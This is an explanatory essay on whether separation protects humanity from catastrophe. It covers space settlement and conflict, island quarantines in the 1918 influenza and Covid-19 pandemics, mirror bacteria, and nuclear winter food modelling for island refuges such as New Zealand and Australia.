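Each new settlement in space would give humanity another place to survive, but it might also add people able to cause a disaster. Sotos recommends modelling each planet separately because one attack need not destroy them all. The table shows how much this matters when every world has 1,000 dangerous actors, each with a *P* of one in a million. It gives the probability of losing every world within a century if nobody resettles a lost one.

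| Number of worlds | No disaster spreads between worlds | One in ten reaches every world | All reach every world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 3.0% | 25.9% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 9.5% | 63.2% |

If one disaster in ten reaches every world, a second world makes humanity much safer, but further worlds raise the risk again, and ten worlds are as dangerous as one. Two worlds are as dangerous as one if about half of the disasters reach both. Adding a small colony with few dangerous actors would leave humanity safer than these figures suggest, while adding one that provoked a war would leave it less safe.

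Inspired by the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Émile Torres argued in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018) that space settlement would provoke wars. Settlers would adapt to different environments, alter their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages, religions and governments, until they could no longer trust one another. Each settlement would arm itself for defence, and its neighbours would think it planned to attack, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. No common government could keep order, because a signal from Earth takes about 20 years to reach a planet such as Gliese 581 d. The settlements could not rely on deterrence either, because a victim with many possible enemies might not know which one to strike back at. A settlement that merely feared its neighbours would then have a reason to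 attack first.

The argument depends on attackers having the advantage. Torres expects weapons to outpace defences, as they often have, and points out that even a brief period of vulnerability could be fatal.

The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković assumed the opposite in a reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. An invader from another star would have to send and supply forces across an enormous distance, while the defenders could observe their own system and concentrate their forces there. The defenders could also destroy whatever the invader had come to seize, and billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. Ćirković adds that divergent groups could fight much more easily on Earth, where they live close together, so an argument against diversity in space applies even more strongly to diversity there.

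Matthew Rendall makes a similar case in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post, arguing that distance removes groups' reasons to fight as well as their means. This may be why Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war. Rendall quotes Deudney's comparison of a settled solar system to the Polynesian islands "with hydrogen bombs", and answers that bombs matter less if they take a long time to arrive and the target can prepare. Deudney also warns of beam weapons that could cross the inner solar system about as fast as a missile crosses the Earth, but accepts that they could not cross greater distances as quickly. One reader of the post cites an estimate that lasers work only up to about one light-second against a target that can react; Mars is always at least about three light-minutes from Earth.

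Torres's attackers act out of fear and need only destroy, so the point about plunder does not apply to them. The point about warning still applies if defenders can detect the weapon and stop it. Another reader of Rendall's post doubts that they always could, and lists self-replicating machines and an artificially triggered vacuum collapse among the inventions that a single reckless colony might be able to unleash. If such weapons are possible, the last column of the table applies, and separation by light years does not help.

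Both sides argue mainly about settlements around other stars, and few of the conditions they rely on would hold for Mars. Ćirković notes that signals cross the solar system in minutes or hours, so the delays that would prevent a common government hardly exist there. He also sees no reason why a Mars colony should produce a new species or a deadly conflict. But the shorter distance also weakens the defender's advantage, and colonists in sealed habitats would be easier to kill than people on Earth. Their safety would depend largely on staying out of Earth's conflicts. Gottlieb observes in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars too.

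## Evidence from epidemics: islands and borders in 1918 and during Covid-19

Islands provide a rough natural experiment on separation. In 1918 and during Covid-19, governments on different islands faced the same disease and made different decisions about their harbours and airports. Those decisions were not random, so differences in wealth, health care and earlier exposure to disease also affect the results.

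### Pacific islands in 1918

The 1918 influenza pandemic infected over a third of the world's population and killed about 50 million people, according to *Back to the Future* (Short, Kedzierska and van de Sandt, 2018). Ships carried it to nearly every inhabited part of the South Pacific.

In *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, McLeod, Baker and colleagues (2008) searched medical journals and government archives for evidence of border control in the region. They found such evidence for 11 countries, territories and states. Four of these had a strict maritime quarantine, in which officials monitored everyone on board for at least a day before letting them ashore. American Samoa required five days, and mainland Australia, Tasmania and New Caledonia required seven. The table gives the death rates for ten of the 11.

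| Place | Quarantine | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict | 0.81 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | Little or none | 7.4 |
| Guam | Little or none | 45 |
| Fiji | Partial | 52 |
| Nauru | Little or none | 160 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 190 |
| Western Samoa | Little or none | 220 |

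The two Samoas make the best comparison because they are neighbours. American Samoa began its quarantine on 23 November 1918 and kept influenza out until 1920. When the disease arrived, officials recorded no deaths from it in a population of about 8,000. Western Samoa lost 19% to 22% of its people, partly because the sick had too little food and medical help. At that rate, American Samoa would have lost about 1,600 people.

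Partial quarantine failed to keep influenza out of Fiji and Tahiti, which let passengers ashore if they had no symptoms. Distance alone did not protect islands either. McLeod and colleagues found only one area in the South Pacific with no reported arrival of the disease by 1922, the remote Lau and Yasawa islands of Fiji. New Caledonia owed its protection to Australia, which quarantined ships bound for it before they sailed. Influenza reached New Caledonia in July 1921.

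However, quarantine cannot explain all the differences in the table. Neither Western Samoa nor New Zealand had a strict quarantine, but Western Samoa's death rate was 30 times New Zealand's. Some countries with land borders also had low death rates. Short and colleagues give rates of 1.2 per 1,000 for Argentina and 1.4 for Uruguay, both lower than Australia's.

Differences between populations account for some of this variation. *Differential Mortality Rates by Ethnicity in 3 Influenza Pandemics Over a Century* (Wilson, Telfar Barnard and colleagues, 2012) cites estimates that indigenous people died at 4.8 times the European rate in Fiji and 16.5 times the European rate in Samoa. Comparing Australia with Nauru therefore mixes the effect of quarantine with the effects of poverty and past exposure. Australia's average death rate was low, but *Health Challenges of the Pacific Region* reports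 that influenza killed half the people in some Aboriginal communities.

McLeod and colleagues could not establish why the places that delayed influenza had fewer deaths when it arrived. The virus may have become milder with time, but they found little good evidence for this or any other explanation.

### Australian states in 1919

Australia's states closed their borders to each other during the influenza pandemic. Holbrook (2022), in *Public Health in a Federation*, describes how the national government first held the disease at the coast. By April 1919 it had detained 228 ships, with about 55,000 passengers and 19,000 crew. In November 1918 the states had agreed on a plan in case influenza got through. An infected state would declare itself infected, and the national government would then control its borders. If a neighbouring state became infected too, the border between them would reopen.

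Influenza appeared in Melbourne, the capital of Victoria, in January 1919. Doctors there recognized it, but Victoria did not declare an outbreak until 28 January, and the national director of quarantine publicly played down the cases. By then a soldier had carried the disease by train to Sydney, in New South Wales. Of the 420 cases then known in Australia, 400 were in Victoria. Officials traced all of the 20 or so in New South Wales to recent arrivals from Victoria or their contacts.

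The other states stopped trusting the plan. New South Wales shut out Victorians, although the agreement required an open border. Queensland stopped trains from New South Wales, stranding about 800 people in the border town of Tenterfield. Western Australia halted the transcontinental train and quarantined everyone aboard. The national government threatened to abandon the agreement unless the states complied, and carried out the threat on 6 February.

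The director of quarantine later called the state borders farcical, but the dates contradict him. Influenza reached Queensland at the end of April, Western Australia in early June and Tasmania in mid-August. Holbrook gives these death rates:

| State | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| New South Wales | 304 |
| Victoria | 243, probably a large underestimate |
| Western Australia | 167 |
| Queensland | 156 |
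| Tasmania | 114 |

Tasmania's figure is higher than the 81 per 100,000 that McLeod and colleagues report, but it is the lowest of the five on either count. New South Wales closed its border after the virus had entered and still had a high death rate. The three states that closed their borders before the virus arrived had lower death rates, although Western Australia's isolation and sparse population also helped.

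Institutional dispersal had mixed effects here. A state that hid its outbreak endangered the others (the weakest-link problem). But the states gained time only because they could act without the consent of the national government, which wanted to keep most land borders open. Western Australia closed its border again for most of 2020, over the prime minister's objections, and life inside the state continued fairly normally.

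### Covid-19 in 193 jurisdictions

In *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared excess deaths, the number above what earlier trends predicted, across 193 sovereign jurisdictions during 2020 and 2021. The age-adjusted average was 64.8 per 100,000 people in the 48 island jurisdictions and 194.3 in the other 145.

Islands might have done better simply because they were richer. The paper also divides jurisdictions into thirds by income, and combining its figures gives the following averages:

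| Income group | Excess deaths per 100,000, islands | Excess deaths per 100,000, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest third | 87 | 296 |
| Middle third | 61 | 212 |
| Richest third | 35 | 76 |

The islands' advantage persists in every income group, so income does not explain it. Region may explain part of it, since the average in sub-Saharan Africa was 312 and most countries there are on the mainland.

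Boyd and colleagues class five places as having an explicit exclusion or elimination strategy: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. These places had the lowest average excess mortality, at −2.1 per 100,000, compared with 166.5 everywhere else. The negative figure means that fewer people died than expected, probably in part because the measures against Covid-19 also stopped other infections.

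That comparison exaggerates the benefit of the strategy, because four of the five are rich and well organized. The average for high-income countries was 27.8, which leaves a gap of about 30 deaths per 100,000 instead of 169. Five cases is also a very small sample, and a government that aimed for zero cases but lost control early might never have been counted. On the other hand, Boyd and colleagues left out Iceland and Japan, which earlier studies had included, even though both had negative excess deaths, so they did not choose the group to make the strategy look good.

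China shows that a country can pursue elimination without being an island. It never banned all arrivals in those two years, but travellers had to spend 14 days in a quarantine facility, seven more at home and another seven under monitoring. Inside the country, the government restricted travel, tracked people digitally and locked down areas with outbreaks. Mongolia, which has land borders only with China and Russia, closed its borders for 406 days and also had negative excess deaths. Land borders can therefore protect a country as a coastline does, but China's approach required close control over people's movements.

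The figures end in 2021, before China abandoned its strategy and the virus spread through its population. New Zealand offers better evidence that delay can have lasting value. It ended its strictest border controls in February 2022, after vaccinating most of its people. Its cumulative excess deaths stayed below zero until April 2023.

#### Did longer closures save lives?

Among islands that closed completely at some point, longer closures were associated with fewer deaths. The correlation was −0.62, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Elsewhere it was −0.13, too weak to distinguish from chance.

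The island result weakened when Boyd and colleagues took government corruption into account, which they could do for only 19 islands. Within that group, the estimated effect of each extra day of closure fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Honest and capable governments may have kept their borders closed longer while also doing other things that saved lives, and 19 islands are too few to separate the effect of closure from the effects of those other measures.

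There are other reasons to be cautious about the correlation. Nine islands never closed completely, and their average excess mortality was 27.5 per 100,000, lower than the 42.3 on islands with long closures and the 102.8 on those with short ones. Causation may also run the other way, because a government that has kept the virus out has a reason to stay closed, while one with a large outbreak has little to gain from it. Finally, the six places in Oceania with the longest closures all have an excess of exactly 0.0. Real death counts are unlikely to match so closely, so these may be modelled values, and including them would strengthen the correlation.

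Earlier research on border closure was divided too. Boyd and colleagues cite one study that found no evidence in favour of closure, and another, covering 166 countries, that found total closures slowed transmission temporarily. The experience of places that combined closure with quarantine and quick action against outbreaks is stronger evidence for closing borders than the number of days they stayed closed. Boyd and colleagues also found no consistent link between closure and economic growth, although islands that depend on tourism may have suffered more than the average suggests.

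### Closing in time and staying closed

Being surrounded by water helps an island because travellers must arrive through a few ports and airports that officials can watch. This advantage only matters if the government uses it, and it may have little time to do so.

Suppose 1,000 travellers reach an island each day. On the first day of a pandemic, one in a million travellers is infected, and this share doubles every five days. The table gives the chance that no infected person has arrived by the time the island closes its border, both for this island and for one with 100 arrivals a day.

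| Days until closure | 1,000 arrivals a day | 100 arrivals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 65% | 96% |
| 40 | 18% | 84% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 60 | Almost zero | 6% |

In this example, a place with a tenth as many visitors gets only about 17 more days of warning. Remoteness delays an epidemic that grows this fast, but the delay helps only if the government acts during it.

A country that closes its border too late to keep a disease out can sometimes still eliminate it. New Zealand shut its border 20 days after its first detected case, and genetic evidence shows that the virus had already entered several times. A lockdown then ended transmission, which was possible because officials could identify infected people and their contacts. Quarantine facilities in Australia and New Zealand also failed repeatedly, so both countries had to keep stopping outbreaks after they closed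 their borders.

Air travel has made islands harder to isolate. *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* (Kool, Pavlin and colleagues, 2013) describes how the 2009 influenza pandemic spread through 23 Pacific countries and territories. By then, commercial flights reached all of them except Tokelau and Pitcairn. The first confirmed case was in French Polynesia in June, after a tourist arrived from Boston, and 19 of the 23 had confirmed cases by August. Many had screened arriving passengers for fever, but this probably achieved little, since people can travel before they feel ill or take medicine that lowers their temperature.

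Tokelau, with about 1,200 people on three atolls, may have been the only country to keep the virus out. Its sole link was a ship from Samoa every two weeks. Travellers had to wait seven days in Samoa before boarding and isolate for seven days after landing, some of them on an uninhabited islet. Tokelau kept up these precautions until it could vaccinate its people. Pitcairn, with about 50 inhabitants, also reported no cases.

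Few places can live with so little contact. Several Pacific governments closed their ports and airports in 2009 but could not keep them closed for more than about two weeks. In 1919 Western Australia ran short of coal, timber, butter and other foods, partly because of a dock strike and partly because the national government cancelled coal shipments. Colebatch, the state's premier, tried to have a supply ship unloaded, and a man died in the resulting clash between police and dockworkers. McLeod and colleagues suggest that islands could keep trading in a future pandemic if crews stayed on board and officials monitored the workers who handled the cargo. This would protect an island only while other countries still produced and shipped what it needed.

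### The cost of isolation

Keeping diseases out for generations leaves a population without immunity. Penman, Gupta and Shanks (2016), in *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century*, report that when outsiders brought common infections to isolated islands, measles killed up to a quarter of the people on some of them, including healthy young adults. An 1875 measles outbreak in Fiji killed more than a fifth of the indigenous population in four months.

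Observers at the time often blamed inherited weakness. Penman and colleagues tested this idea with a model of three new diseases reaching an island of 1,000 people. Without any genetic change, the model could reproduce a sudden loss of at least 20% of the population, followed by much smaller losses when the diseases returned 15 years later. It did so most easily when a disease became less deadly as more people acquired immunity.

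That pattern has two likely causes. Measles and smallpox are more severe in adults, and on an island with no previous exposure, adults catch them along with the children. When most adults are ill at once, few are left to nurse the sick or provide food. Later measles epidemics in Fiji killed a progressively smaller share of those infected. Penman and colleagues conclude that Pacific islands today are unlikely to face a greater risk of mass death from new diseases than other regions.

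Isolation also affected who died in 1918. In most of the world, older people fared better than young adults, probably because they had been exposed to a related virus in their youth. Short and colleagues report that remote populations, including Indigenous Australians and Alaskan Natives, lacked this protection and that many of their elderly died.

Escaping one epidemic can therefore postpone deaths instead of preventing them. The 1918 pandemic bypassed Niue, New Guinea and the Marshall Islands, but deadly influenza epidemics struck them decades later, even though the viruses were not especially dangerous elsewhere. American Samoa fared better in 1920. A modern refuge could avoid much of this risk by vaccinating its people against known diseases and closing only in an emergency. Against a new pathogen, it would have to stay closed until it had a vaccine or treatment, or until the disease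 had died out elsewhere.

### Choosing refuges in advance

*Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) ranks island nations by how well they might preserve humanity and a technological civilization through a catastrophic pandemic. It combines 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia ranks first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58.

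These scores do not measure the probability of survival, and a different choice of indices would change them. Boyd and Wilson found support for the ranking in the early months of Covid-19, when islands did relatively well, but that was a mild test. They also discuss weaknesses in even the best candidates. Iceland never fully closed to European tourists and chose to limit the disease instead of eliminating it, which would be disastrous with a far deadlier virus. Australia and New Zealand have close ties, so an infection that entered one could easily reach the other, and they offer less protection than two independent refuges would.

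### Pathogens that borders cannot stop

The successes of 1918 and 2020 were against diseases that caused symptoms within days. Australia's director of quarantine put the incubation period of influenza at two to three days, so a week in quarantine was long enough to reveal most infections. A pathogen that spread for months without symptoms would get through a week's quarantine, and would also delay the decision to close the border. In the example above, a government that first learned of the disease on day 60 would almost certainly be too late on the busier island, and would have only a 6% chance of being in time on the quieter one.

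A deliberate attack could remove the warning in another way. If an attacker released the pathogen at many airports and infected a hundred times as many travellers on the first day, each island in the example would lose about 33 days of warning. An attacker could also release it on the islands. Closing the borders would then have no effect on the first outbreak, but barriers between towns or smaller islands might still slow its spread.

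A pathogen that persists in the environment is a harder problem, because a refuge cannot reopen when the human outbreak ends. Mirror bacteria are the extreme example. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but researchers can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA.

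*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, might cause lethal infections in humans, animals and plants. The 38 scientists who wrote it included some who had hoped to create such bacteria. Immune systems recognize most bacteria by the shape of their molecules and might not respond to the reversed shapes. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce in mirror bacteria, and many microscopic predators could not digest them. The bacteria could still grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, which are common in soil, water and living bodies.

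The newest assessment, by Cooper and Sweere (2026) in *Microbial Primer*, explains that animals, people and ocean currents could spread mirror bacteria as fast as ordinary ones. An island could turn back ships, but it could not keep out birds or seawater. Most arrivals would probably die out, but any population that established itself would be almost impossible to remove, so each arrival would add to the risk. If an island had a 5% chance each year of a population establishing itself, it would have only an 8% chance of staying free of mirror bacteria for fifty years.

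Medicine would offer partial protection at best. Cooper and Sweere expect some existing antibiotics, such as fluoroquinolones, to work against mirror bacteria, and researchers might develop vaccines. But antibiotics usually need help from the immune system to clear an infection, and they might not get it. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) adds that protecting every affected species and the wider environment would probably be impossible. A sealed refuge with its own food supply might last longer than an open island, but its people would have to keep it sealed for as long as the bacteria survived outside.

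These are predictions about an organism that does not exist. Cooper and Sweere accept that a shortage of suitable food would slow the growth of mirror bacteria, but argue that the bacteria could still multiply if very little killed them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* says that the immune system would have some defence, because the outer coats of some natural bacteria contain right-handed amino acids and people can make antibodies against them. But it says this limited response would probably not be enough.

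In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. There is therefore still time to prevent it, but prevention depends on every capable laboratory refraining. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues argue that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They recommend that the United States begin by working with China and other scientific powers on shared restraint, and commit to not creating mirror life even if it suspects others of trying.

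## Simulations of nuclear war and of who could still grow food

Distance protects people from most of the direct effects of nuclear weapons. The flash can start fires several kilometres away, the blast wave wrecks buildings, and the most radioactive fallout lands within a day, although finer particles travel much further. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a US National Academies review that Congress requested, sets all of its war scenarios in the Northern Hemisphere, so no weapons would explode in countries south of the equator.

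The cold and darkness of a nuclear winter would reach every country, including those that stayed out of the war, but a few might still grow enough food for their people. The most widely used estimates come from a 2022 study that combined models of climate, crops and fisheries. In the largest war it simulated, the explosions kill 360 million people, and about 5.3 billion others run out of food.

### From warheads to soot

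A war causes a nuclear winter only if weapons hit places with plenty to burn, the fires spread, the smoke contains enough soot, and the soot rises above the rain clouds. The amount of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere is roughly the product of the inputs for each step, so errors multiply. If four of the inputs could each be off by a factor of two, the true amount could be anywhere from a sixteenth of the central estimate to sixteen times as much.

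The number of weapons is the first uncertain input. The National Academies committee criticized older studies for assuming tens of thousands of warheads, far more than exist today. It thought a country would fire about half of its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, its middle one 400 and its regional one 150. The 2022 study assumed 4,400 weapons on urban targets in its largest war, more than twice as many as in the committee's largest scenario. The committee also wanted future studies to include targets outside cities.

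The committee judged fires and their emissions to be among the least certain parts of the chain. If a district holds enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose strong column of rising air lifts the smoke. With less fuel, the wind may instead drive the fire forward in a line. Nobody knows well how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or whether the blast wave would put out more fires than it started. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed.

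Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which lifts them further. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose high into the stratosphere in this way, travelled around the world and lasted for months. But those fires sent up at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, while the smallest war in the 2022 study sends up 5 million, at least 250 times as much. The wildfires also do not show how much soot a burning city would send up.

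### The dispute over soot

Scientists largely agree that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. The review *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the 2022 study with work by Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who expect less soot and milder effects. Boyd and Wilson's *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor* cites an intermediate estimate of 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% range of 14 to 66 million. It treats the 150 million tonnes in the 2022 study's largest war as close to a worst case.

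In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Andrew Ross (2025) links the disagreement to the scientists' employers. By his account, researchers at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, have doubted it. If the cooling would be severe, a country that destroyed its enemy without being hit could still starve. Ross argues that the laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike available, and so have an interest in rejecting this conclusion.

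Such an interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' calculations, but it is not evidence about soot, and Ross accepts that the uncertainties are real. Outside researchers have found the Los Alamos work hard to check because its data and code are not easily available. But much of the case for severe cooling comes from a few researchers, and many of their papers reuse the same climate simulations, so ten papers that agree may amount to only one or two independent results.

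The National Academies committee ran no models and did not estimate how much cooling any of its scenarios would cause. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The United Nations has also appointed a panel of 21 experts. The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The panel was still working in November 2026, when a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with weapons, appeared as *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

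If the sceptics are right, distance would protect most countries from the climate effects of a nuclear war as well as from the explosions. Those countries could still lose much of their trade.

### From lost sunlight to lost harvests

In the 2022 study, average temperatures over the world's cropland fall by at most 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by 14.8°C with 150 million. For comparison, the global average, which includes the oceans, was about 5°C lower than now during the last Ice Age. The cooling is greatest one to two years after the war and lasts more than ten years.

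The researchers modelled maize, wheat, rice and soybeans. In the 5-million-tonne case, the world's farms produce 7% fewer calories from these crops over the first five years, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. The loss reaches about 50% with 47 million tonnes and 90% with 150 million.

The next table shows how unequal the losses are. It gives the change in food available in each country the year after the war, assuming that international trade has stopped and farmers feed their animals as usual.

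| Country | 5 million tonnes of soot | 27 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | −5% | −2% | −67% |
| Pakistan | −1% | +19% | −85% |
| France | +2% | −17% | −98% |
| United Kingdom | +1% | −41% | −89% |
| United States | −11% | −62% | −99% |
| Russia | +1% | −83% | −99% |

India and Pakistan fight the wars in the first two columns, yet in the second the soot does far more harm to food supplies in Russia and the United States than in India and Pakistan. Crops near the northern limit of farming get barely enough warmth to ripen, so a few degrees of cooling can stop them from doing so. These figures leave out the damage that bombs would do to Indian and Pakistani farms, roads and ports. Even so, they show that distance from the fighting does little to protect a country from the cold. Its latitude matters more, as does being near an ocean, which cools more slowly than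 land.

The crop model left out some dangers, including killing frosts and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. It also left out some remedies, such as hardier varieties and new farmland in warmer regions. Later modelling has found that moving crops to more suitable places could make up for a substantial part of the loss, but that a shortage of fertilizer and pesticides could cut production by as much as 70%. Part of that cut would add to the losses from cold. Nobody has yet calibrated a crop model for the dim light of a nuclear winter, though researchers have begun testing how plants grow in it.

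### From lost harvests to deaths

To estimate deaths, the 2022 study assumed that each country would have to live on its own food once its stores were gone, and that people would eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. The researchers then calculated how many people each country could supply with 1,911 kilocalories a day and counted everyone else as without food.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of the next year |
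|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends heavily on the assumption that trade stops. Even with no war and normal harvests, ending the food trade would leave about 5% of the study's 6.7 billion people, or roughly 350 million, without enough to eat. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war scenario, where people also eat grain meant for livestock. In that scenario, the loss of trade may do more harm than the cold.

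Trade could also prevent many of the deaths in the larger regional wars. With 47 million tonnes of soot, farms and fisheries would still produce enough for everyone, provided that people ate all the grain now fed to animals, households wasted nothing, and countries shared the food equally. Poor distribution, as well as poor harvests, would therefore leave 2.5 billion people without food in that scenario. With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough, because the world would have 71% less to eat than before the war even if people ate half of the livestock grain and wasted no food at home.

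Other foods might fill part of that gap. Researchers have proposed seaweed, crops grown in simple greenhouses, sugar from wood and protein that microbes make from natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of diets based on such foods, suggests that adequate nutrition would be technically possible even with 150 million tonnes of soot. Other modelling suggests that these foods, with continued trade and aid, could prevent most or even all of the famine deaths. These are estimates of what a well-organized world could achieve, and they don't cover how likely governments would be to cooperate just after a nuclear war. The factories, electricity and shipping that the plans rely on might also not survive the war.

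### Five islands that pass the food test

If trade did stop, some islands could still feed themselves. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, reduced each country's food production by the loss that the crop simulation predicted and checked whether at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day remained. Of 38 island nations, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu met that threshold in the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot.

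The table gives preliminary figures from the two researchers' own summary, some of which they revised before publication. It includes three countries that failed.

| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | With 150 million tonnes of soot | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 214,000 |
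| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | 231,000 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | None |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | None |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | None |

Australia's lead depends largely on wheat, which would supply almost half of its calories once trade stopped. The simulation predicts that Australian wheat yields would fall little or even rise in cooler weather, but this prediction is based on treating all wheat as spring wheat, which farmers sow in spring instead of autumn. If that assumption is wrong for Australian conditions, most of the spare food shown in the table could disappear.

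The surplus is also small compared with the need. Together, the five countries could feed about 90 million people beyond their own populations, while Indonesia and the Philippines alone would have about 105 million people they could not feed. Boyd and Wilson warn that Australia should expect refugees, and possibly invaders, to arrive by way of South-East Asia. The ocean would make the journey harder, but people facing starvation would have a strong reason to attempt it.

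Distance gives less protection to a country whose alliances make it a target. Australia belongs to AUKUS, a defence pact with the United States and Britain, and hosts the Pine Gap intelligence station. An enemy might attack it with an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can disable electrical equipment over a wide area. Boyd thinks such an attack would probably affect New Zealand too. He recommends preparing at least two islands, in different hemispheres, so that one event is less likely to disable both. Iceland is the only one of the five in the Northern Hemisphere.

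### New Zealand's crops and its fuel

A food shortage seems unlikely in New Zealand, because its food exports normally contain 3.9 times the calories that its people eat. Boyd and Wilson calculated that the milk powder it now exports could supply about 90% of the population's calories even in a severe nuclear winter.

But most of those exports are dairy products. Trucks must take the milk to large factories every day, and the trucks and farms run on imported diesel. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) therefore asked whether the country could live on hardy crops that need less processing. They considered a war with no nuclear winter and three nuclear winters that cut yields by 8%, 28% and 61%. For each scenario, they calculated the smallest area of land that would give every New Zealander 8,686 kilojoules (about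 2,080 kilocalories) and 81 grams of protein a day.

The best combination was wheat on 97% of the land and carrots on the rest. With normal yields, it would need 116,000 hectares, or 19% of the country's cropland. With a 61% loss, it would need 297,000 hectares, or 48%. New Zealand has enough land, but it does not currently grow enough of these crops:

| Fall in yields | Cropland needed | Share of the population's calories from current hardy crops |
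|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 74% |
| 8% | 20% | 69% |
| 28% | 26% | 54% |
| 61% | 48% | 29% |

In the worst case, farmers would have to plant nearly 290,000 hectares of wheat, compared with 43,500 in 2021, and they would need the seed before the war interrupted imports. But if frost-sensitive crops, meat and milk supplied half of the diet, current production of frost-resistant crops could cover the other half in every scenario except the worst, where it would provide 59% of what was needed. Those other foods could plausibly supply half because New Zealand's pasture grasses resist frost. However, the 8% and 61% losses come from the 2022 simulation that Boyd and Wilson also relied on, so the two studies are not independent evidence that New Zealand could feed itself.

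Food production also depends on other imports. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all of its refined fuel. In 2022, only 1.2% of its vehicles were electric, and almost all of its food travelled by road. It imports medicines, fertilizer, pesticides, tyres, lubricating oil and many spare parts, and often flies in foreign specialists to repair essential machinery. Some banks store important data overseas.

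These shortages would affect one another. Farmers could grow canola for biodiesel, but then neither the land nor the crop would be available for food. Some might grow poppies to replace imported morphine. A tractor that needed a replacement part would stand idle even if there was fuel, and a city could go hungry despite plenty of grain in the countryside if trucks could not deliver it.

This dependence is why Boyd and Wilson disagree with Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* that it was hard to see why New Zealand would not survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. They think that, without preparation, the country could fall back to something like eighteenth-century farming as its fuel and equipment ran out. In a statement from the University of Otago (2023), Boyd said that New Zealand could preserve an industrial society but that it was "not 'plug-and-play'". Wilson added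 that the country had become less resilient since the 1980s, as it came to rely more on imported diesel and digital systems.

Human extinction seems unlikely if several islands can feed their people. The greater danger for these islands is losing the industry they would need to help the rest of the world rebuild. Nobody knows how far the islands would decline, because Boyd and Wilson identified weak points without simulating how the whole economy would respond. Governments might ration fuel successfully, as New Zealand rationed petrol in the Second World War, but New Zealand still had allies to trade with then.

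Several remedies would be worthwhile even without a war. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the government study a seed reserve, local biodiesel, renewed refining of New Zealand's own oil, and better use of the electrified railway. If trucks stopped, farmers could walk their animals to the railway or to a nearby abattoir. They also recommend finding out whether ships could keep running to Australia, which has wheat and liquid fuel to sell. Shipping between the two countries would let each make up for some of the other's shortages, but both would then have reason to fear an attack on either.

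### Grain from Russia after Tambora

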